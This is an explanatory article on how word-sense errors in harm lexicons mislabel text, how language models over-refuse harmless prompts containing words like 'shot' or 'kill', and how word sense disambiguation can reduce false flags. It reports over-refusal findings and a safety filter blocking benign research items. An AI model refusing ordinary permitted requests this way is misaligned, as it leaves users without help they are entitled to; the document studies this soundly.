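A word's score can be predicted from the word alone. In Qwen3.5-4B, a simple statistical model predicted the scores of 71,583 words using only the list of numbers that the network assigns to each word before processing any context. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.84 when the model used the hidden states that the network computes for each word on its own.

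The experiment shows that words have a typical effect on refusal, but it doesn't show whether a sentence can override that effect, because the method removed most of the context. Each score is an average over dozens of prompts, and in each prompt the word is added at the end, with no part in the sentence. A "shot" added after a question about gardening doesn't mean an injection or a pellet, so the scores can't show whether the model reacts differently to those two meanings.

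The scores also change with the prompts used to measure them. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita ran four scans on Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different set of prompts. Two of the sets included harmful prompts. The table compares the other two scans, one using harmless prompts that the model refused and one using harmless prompts that it almost never refused. A percentile of 91 means that the word scored higher than 91% of the vocabulary.

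| Word | Percentile, refused prompts | Percentile, answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| shoot | 91 | 25 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |

The rank correlation between these two scans was only 0.32. The scan with refused prompts was much better at predicting how 40 test words would affect refusals of new prompts (0.92 against 0.55). The scan with answered prompts gave high scores to "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which had no effect on refusals. But even the better scan describes prompts that were already close to being refused, so "shoot" may matter a great deal in those prompts and hardly at all in an everyday question about photography.

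The highest-scoring words are mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. Few of them have a common harmless meaning, so a list of them would cause far fewer sense errors than one containing "shot".

Results on XSTest are also direct evidence that context matters. "Kill" was the highest-scoring word in both the harmless and the harmful questions, but the hidden states for whole questions separated the two groups well. A randomly chosen harmful question lay further towards refusal than a randomly chosen harmless one 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model.

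In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave three language models pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that holds money. The hidden states for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers. Swapping the states between sentences changed the models' predictions accordingly, so the models use the distinction. The study didn't measure refusals, but its results and the airport example suggest that a model can represent the right sense and still refuse. If so, better disambiguation inside the model wouldn't be enough, and the model would also have to learn to answer when the sense is harmless.

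A single direction may not fully describe refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though steering a model along any of them made it refuse harmless requests more often.

### The untested link to taxonomies

The link between errors in a taxonomy of words and chatbot refusals is an inference from separate findings. No published study shows such an error causing a refusal, and none of the refusal studies above traces an over-refusal to a wrong label. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita don't claim that safety training causes the effects they measured. They suggest scoring the vocabulary at several points during training to see when the sensitivity appears.

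A lack of harmless training examples could also explain these refusals, as with classifiers, even if no taxonomy was used. An experiment would have to separate this effect from that of sense errors.

Researchers could start with a model that has had no refusal training, and build a word list from an automatic taxonomy. They would run the list over real user requests and pick out, say, 200 harmless ones that it flagged because of a wrong sense. Then they would train four copies of the model on the same harmful and ordinary requests, with these differences:

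| Copy | Added to the training data |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Sense errors | The 200 wrongly flagged requests, with refusals |
| Other errors | 200 harmless requests without listed words, with refusals |
| Corrected | The 200 wrongly flagged requests, with helpful answers |

The harmful requests should include the listed words in their harmful senses, so that the baseline copy could learn the wrong rule from correct labels. The test would use new harmless requests, each in two versions, such as "Where can I get a flu shot?" and the same question with "jab". It should also include harmful requests to check whether the corrected copy has become too willing to answer.

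If sense errors cause refusals, the copy trained on them should refuse the "shot" version more often than the baseline copy, with a smaller increase for "jab". The copy with other errors should show no such gap between the versions. If the baseline copy refuses "shot" almost as often as the copy with sense errors, missing examples are enough to explain the refusals, and correcting the taxonomy would help little.

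Existing tests are too small for this. Researchers would need roughly 270 test requests for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 7%, but XSTest has only 25 homonym questions. They would need more requests if many shared the same few words. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce models that refuse different things.

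## Word sense disambiguation before flagging

Developers can catch many sense errors by checking the sense of each matched word before they label the text. When a program finds "shot" in a sentence, a second program predicts which sense the writer meant, and the sentence gets the label "weapons" only if that sense is the one listed in the taxonomy. A taxonomy built from senses instead of words still needs this check, because ordinary text doesn't mark which sense of a word is meant.

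### How programs choose a sense

In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed identifying a word's sense by counting the words its sentence shares with each dictionary definition. WordNet's definition of the injection sense of "shot" mentions a syringe, and its definition of the pellet sense mentions a firearm. In "She put the syringe away after his flu shot", the word "syringe" matches the injection definition. The method fails on "He had his shot on Tuesday" because the sentence shares no useful word with either definition.

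Newer programs compare vectors instead of spellings. One neural network turns the word in its sentence into a vector, and another does the same for each definition. The program picks the sense *s* with the highest

score(*s*) = vector of the word in context · vector of the definition of *s*.

The dot stands for a product that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training on sense-labelled sentences adjusts both networks until the right definition tends to score highest. This design, called a bi-encoder, can handle a word that never occurred in training if a dictionary defines it, but it can't choose a sense that the dictionary lacks.

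A classifier that uses contextual vectors doesn't need sense definitions. A model such as BERT computes a vector for one occurrence of the word, and a small network trained on labelled examples predicts the word's sense from that vector. For a harm lexicon, the network can use just two labels, "listed sense" and "another sense".

Training matters because a general-purpose model's vectors may barely separate a word's senses. In *PejorativITy*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) studied the Italian word *balena*, which means "whale" but is also an insult for a fat woman. They compared its vector with that of *cetaceo* ("cetacean"). Before training, the average similarity was 0.26 in neutral tweets and 0.22 in insulting ones. After training, the averages were 0.36 and 0.04.

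Scott and colleagues found that the vectors for two senses of a word move closer together again in a language model's late layers, even though those layers determine its predictions. A program that compares late-layer vectors can therefore miss a distinction that the model uses.

Asking a language model to choose the sense takes the least preparation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that marks the word in its sentence and includes the five sentences before it and the one after. The prompt also lists every WordNet sense of the word with a number, a definition, synonyms and examples, and the model returns the number of the sense it chooses. For "fields" in a passage about an English village church, the list has 17 senses, including enclosed farmland, an open plain and a battlefield. In tests on two versions of Google's open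 model Gemma, the extra sentences raised accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points and the synonyms by 0.5 to 0.7.

*WiC is Not WSD* (2026) reports that language models averaged 92.7% when they chose a word's sense from a list of broad senses, but only 84.9% when they judged whether two sentences used a word in the same sense. A developer should therefore ask a model to choose the sense of "shot" from such a list, rather than ask whether the word has the same sense as in a sample sentence about ammunition.

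### Accuracy in 2026

Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. The "broad senses" column merges WordNet senses that differ only slightly. ConSeC and BEM are older programs trained on sense-labelled text, and BEM is a bi-encoder.

| System | WordNet senses | Broad senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
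| Gemma 4 26B | 89.4% | 95.6% |
| ConSeC | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| BEM | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Always the most common sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |

The broad senses are the better guide for a harm lexicon, which has no use for the difference between two kinds of field.

The scores depend partly on corrections to the test's answer key. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 doubtful items, changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. GPT-5.5 scored 91.8% before the corrections. The reviewers saw only items on which most versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old answer, so the review could fix mistakes that had counted against GPT-5.5 but not ones that had counted in its favour. Still, the corrections also added 3.3 points to the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been chosen.

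Cost varies far more than accuracy. At its most accurate setting, GPT-5.5 costs about $10,700 per million words checked. Gemma 4 31B reaches 92.4% for about $35. Philippov and colleagues also trained a small bi-encoder, LENS, on labels from a stronger model. It scores 90.5%, or 87.4% on the uncorrected test, and costs about 13 cents per million words. Checking 35 million matches, roughly the number of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist removed, would cost about $375,000 with GPT-5.5, $1,200 with Gemma and $5 with LENS.

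Safety filters can interfere with the check. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked 297 of the 4,861 items (6.1%), nearly all from two documents, and the researchers had to send those items to another Claude model. That test covered general vocabulary, so a filter would probably block a larger share of sentences selected with a harm lexicon.

### Rare senses

Most words in ordinary text are used with a common meaning, so a high average score can hide poor results on rare senses. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) used two harder tests. The 42D test has 370 examples of rare or specialised senses, and hardEN has 476 examples that the best earlier systems got wrong.

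They first trained three small language models on sense-labelled text. The table shows scores before and after:

| Model | General test | 42D | hardEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.1 → 76.2 | 47.1 → 23.4 | 34.2 → 10.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.8 → 76.2 | 62.9 → 29.9 | 34.5 → 12.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.5 → 76.6 | 43.2 → 35.6 | 29.4 → 17.6 |

Training raised every model's general score but lowered its scores on both hard tests. Sumanathilaka and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where common senses are much more frequent.

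Their remedy is to collect the same amount of evidence for each sense. A language model discards the senses that contradict the sentence, then searches the web for two example sentences for each remaining sense. Another step checks for missing examples and has them filled in. A separate model without web access then chooses the sense.

GPT-4o's score on 42D rose from 76.8 to 86.0. It scored only 70.3, worse than with no examples, when the examples came from a collection that favours common senses. The best score on hardEN was 67.0, but some of the remaining errors may be correct answers marked wrong, because hardEN comes from the benchmark whose answer key Philippov and colleagues had to correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better on both tests.

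The effect of a bias towards common senses depends on the listed word. Ammunition is a rare sense of "shot", so a biased program would remove most of the false flags but also the correct flags on many sentences about ammunition. The dangerous sense of "bomb" is the common one, so the same program would keep flagging sentences in which chemists use the word for a sealed vessel used to measure heat.

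### Precision after the check

The effect on the labels depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of matches that have the listed sense, *r* the share of those that the check keeps, and *f* the share of the other matches that it wrongly lets through. Out of *N* matches, the check keeps *srN* with the listed sense and (1 − *s*)*fN* with another sense. The share of correct labels among those it keeps is therefore

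precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

In the invented example of 1,000 sentences with "shot", 50 are about ammunition, so *s* = 0.05. With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the check keeps 45 of those 50 and lets through 95 of the other 950. Precision rises from 5% to 45/140, or 32%. The check removes nine tenths of the wrong labels, but about two thirds of the remaining labels are wrong.

The check multiplies the ratio of right to wrong labels by *r*/*f*, which is 9 here. For a word whose listed sense is rare, a small *f* matters most:

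| Other senses let through (*f*) | Wrong labels | Right labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 5% | 48 | 45 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 45 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 45 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for *r* and *f*. A program that always answers "not ammunition" labels 95% of these sentences correctly but keeps none of the 50 that the developer wants. The program with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 labels only 90% correctly but is far more useful.

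If the best models' 1.3% error rate on broad senses applied equally to every sense of "shot", precision would be about 80%. It could be higher, because confusing a shot at goal with a guess doesn't affect precision, or lower, because ammunition is a rare sense. A developer can measure it by labelling a sample by hand. With 1,000 sentences, the 95% interval would be about 8% to 12% for *f*, but 79% to 96% for *r*, because only 50 of the sentences would be used to estimate *r*.

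The 855 sentences that the check correctly clears are also useful if the developer keeps them with the label "harmless", because classifiers and chatbots often lack harmless examples of the word.

### PejorativITy

Muti and colleagues tested whether identifying a word's sense first helps a classifier detect misogyny in Italian tweets. They collected candidate insults from ten native speakers, the search terms of two earlier misogyny datasets and a public list of obscene words. They kept 24 words with a neutral main meaning that people on Twitter also use to insult women, such as *balena*, *gallina* ("hen", or a stupid woman) and *cozza* ("mussel", or an ugly or clingy woman).

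The dataset has 1,200 tweets, 50 for each word. Each tweet has one label for whether the word is pejorative and another for whether the tweet is misogynous. Six annotators first labelled 100 tweets as a trial and agreed only moderately, so a single expert labelled the full set.

The system has two steps, both using AlBERTo, a BERT model trained on Italian tweets. One copy decides whether the word is pejorative in the tweet. It had an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect). The system then passes this answer to a second copy, which decides whether the tweet is misogynous. Muti and colleagues tried two ways of passing it on:

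- Concatenation adds a sentence to the end of the tweet, such as "The word balena is not pejorative".
- Substitution replaces the word with an unambiguous one, so that *balena* becomes *cetaceo* or *grassa* ("fat").

The test set had 96 tweets, 68 of them not misogynous. The last two rows replace the first model's answers with the expert's labels to show how much a perfect first step would help.

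| Sense information | Overall F1 | F1 for misogynous tweets | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Concatenation | 0.75 | 0.68 | 16 |
| Substitution | 0.77 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Concatenation, expert labels | 0.83 | 0.78 | not reported |
| Substitution, expert labels | 0.87 | 0.82 | not reported |

The F1 scores are averages over three runs, but the false positive counts don't quite match them and may come from a single run. With 25 false positives among 68 harmless tweets, the F1 for harmless tweets could be at most 0.77, but the paper reports 0.79. The average scores imply roughly 17 false positives without sense information, 18 with concatenation and 15 with substitution, while missed misogynous tweets fall from about 11 to 5. The gain in F1 looks real, but it may have come mostly from catching more misogyny rather than from fewer false flags.

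The two benchmarks, AMI-2018 and AMI-2020, each have 1,000 test tweets. Few of these contain any of the 24 words.

| | AMI-2018 | AMI-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Test tweets with a listed word | 34 | 192 |
| F1 on those tweets, no sense information | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| F1 on those tweets, concatenation | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| F1 on those tweets, substitution | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| False positives in all tweets, no sense information | 107 | 127 |
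| False positives in all tweets, concatenation | 107 | 126 |
| False positives in all tweets, substitution | 112 | 121 |

Concatenation helped a little on the tweets with listed words, though on AMI-2018 the gain of 0.03 is about one tweet. F1 on the full test sets rose by at most 0.01. On AMI-2020, false positives fell by one tweet with concatenation and six with substitution, though Muti and colleagues call the drop clear. Most of the false positives on these benchmarks must have another cause, since disambiguation barely reduced them.

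Substitution can also introduce errors. *Balena* ("whale") is also a form of the verb "to flash", so neutral tweets received the words for both "cetacean" and "flash", although only one could fit. Another listed word, *acida*, can mean "sour" or "peevish". Its neutral replacement, *aspra*, doesn't work in phrases like "sour cream".

A mistake in the first step can also make a correct classification wrong. The classifier without sense information recognised a tweet mocking a "whale" in very short shorts as misogynous. The first model judged "whale" to be neutral, and both versions of the classifier with sense information misclassified the tweet.

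### Hate senses without a dictionary

*Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses "sense" to mean one of the classifier's own labels, such as "hateful", rather than a dictionary meaning. The model computes a vector for each token and for the name of each label, and a token's "hate sense" is the label with the most similar vector. The model then adds that label's vector to the token's and classifies the text from the results. An extra term in the training objective encourages the most common hateful sense among the tokens to match the label of the whole text.

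Shah and colleagues compared this with plain BERT on two datasets. Average accuracy across the targeted groups rose from 71% to 74% on the first and from 66% to 72% on the second. Accuracy on all test texts fell by one point on both. On the first dataset, accuracy rose from 41% to 59% for texts about Black women and from 43% to 57% for texts about gay men, but fell from 86% to 82% for texts about South Asians and from 60% to 56% for texts about Hispanic people. Some groups had as few as 25 test texts, so a single text could change a group's accuracy by four points.

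The method would do little to disambiguate "shot" on a weapons list, because it learns word senses from the labels of whole texts and would also learn the errors in those labels. The paper doesn't report false positives, so it is also unclear whether the method reduces them.

### When one sense is only sometimes hateful

A term used in the same dictionary sense may be hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. "Carrot cruncher" is British slang for someone from the countryside. *Hateful Word in Context Classification* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2024) includes two sentences that use the term with this definition. In one, the writer jokes about having become a carrot cruncher, and all three annotators marked the term "not hateful". In the other, someone uses it to insult an opponent, and all three marked it "strongly hateful".

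The HateWiC dataset has 4,029 example sentences from Wiktionary for 826 terms that have at least one offensive or derogatory sense. Three people rated the term in each sentence, and all three agreed on whether it was hateful in only 60% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.45. For 319 of the 1,888 senses (17%), the majority rating was hateful for some examples and not for others. The true share is probably higher, because a sense with only one example can't show variation.

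Hoeken and colleagues then trained classifiers on the word's vector, on a vector of its Wiktionary definition, or on both. These are the results for HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive text:

| Input | All sentences | Senses with consistent ratings | Senses with mixed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in context | 75% | 82% | 55% |
| Definition | 78% | 91% | 44% |
| Both | 80% | 91% | 49% |

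Definitions helped overall but made results worse on mixed senses. This is expected, because a classifier that uses only the definition has to give the same answer for every sentence with that sense. Even the best input did only slightly better than chance on mixed senses. For a list of slurs, then, choosing the right sense every time would still leave many cases undecided. "Shot" should be easier, because telling a vaccination from a pellet doesn't require judging the writer's attitude.

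A follow-up study, *Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025), examined why the annotators disagreed. It found that an annotator's tendency to see hate can vary with the kind of word. For example, annotators who rarely marked anything as hateful disagreed with the majority relatively often about words for appearance or social class. On a scale where 0 means no association, disagreement had an association of 0.14 with the annotator's identity, 0.07 with the aspect of a person that the word describes, and 0.29 with the combination of the two. The last figure exaggerates the effect, because there are about 600 combinations of annotator and aspect, enough to produce a score of roughly 0.2 by chance.

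Models in the follow-up predicted individual ratings with 65% to 70% accuracy. Models given no information about the annotator produced the same answer for all three annotators. Adding that information produced some disagreement, but the simulated annotators still agreed more than the real ones, with an alpha of at least 0.72 against 0.45. A system that outputs a single verdict on such words will hide the disagreement among the people whose ratings it learned from.

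### The right sense and harm

A text can be harmless even when everyone agrees that it uses a word in the listed sense, as with the lead shot from a shipwreck. If *h* is the share of listed-sense matches that are harmful, and the check keeps harmful and harmless ones equally often, then the share of kept matches that are harmful is *h* times the precision above. With 32% precision and *h* at 20%, about 6% of the kept sentences would be harmful.

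Of the 1,200 tweets in *PejorativITy*, 397 are misogynous, so flagging every tweet with a listed word would be right 33% of the time. The word is pejorative in 581 tweets, and 391 of these are misogynous. With perfect disambiguation, flagging only the pejorative uses would raise precision to 67% and miss only 6 misogynous tweets. The other 190 pejorative uses are mostly reported speech or insults aimed at men. In one, the writer tells a woman that she is beautiful and asks how she can call herself a *balena*.

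### Reading the whole text

A classifier can also judge the whole text without assigning a sense to any word. *Explain the Flag* compares the two approaches on tweets that people labelled for hate speech. In one, a program finds words from a list of hate terms and Claude Sonnet 3.7 decides whether each is offensive in context. In the other, the same model reads the tweet without the list and decides whether it attacks people for their identity. The combined system flags a tweet if either method does.

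| Language | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | List, then sense check | 94% | 29% |
| English | Whole text | 93% | 76% |
| English | Either | 92% | 89% |
| French | List, then sense check | 100% | 29% |
| French | Whole text | 96% | 86% |
| French | Either | 96% | 91% |
| Greek | List, then sense check | 87% | 30% |
| Greek | Whole text | 76% | 87% |
| Greek | Either | 75% | 92% |

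The sense check missed about 70% of the hateful tweets, mainly because many contain no listed term. It was hardly more precise than reading the whole text in English, and clearly more precise only in Greek, where the model seems to be weaker. The list still helped in English, where the whole-text method alone missed 24% of the hateful tweets and both methods together missed 11%. About half of the test tweets were hateful, so the precision of all three methods would be much lower on ordinary traffic.

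Reading the whole text can also handle quotation and harmless discussion, which choosing a word sense does not address. But it requires a language model to process every text, while the sense check is needed only for texts that contain a listed word. The sense check also records the sense it chose, so a reviewer can see at once when it has wrongly labeled "shot" as ammunition.

*PejorativITy* suggests that sense information helps most when a classifier has little training data. Its baseline classifier already read the whole tweet, and adding sense information helped most when there were only about 1,100 training tweets. With the benchmarks' 4,000 to 5,000 training tweets, the gain was smaller and limited to tweets with listed words. A large language model's training data includes many thousands of examples of the common senses of "shot", so a developer who can afford to run one on every text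 should probably ask it directly whether the text is harmful. Disambiguation is more useful for correcting labels that a word list has already produced, or as a cheap check when the developer can afford only a small model.
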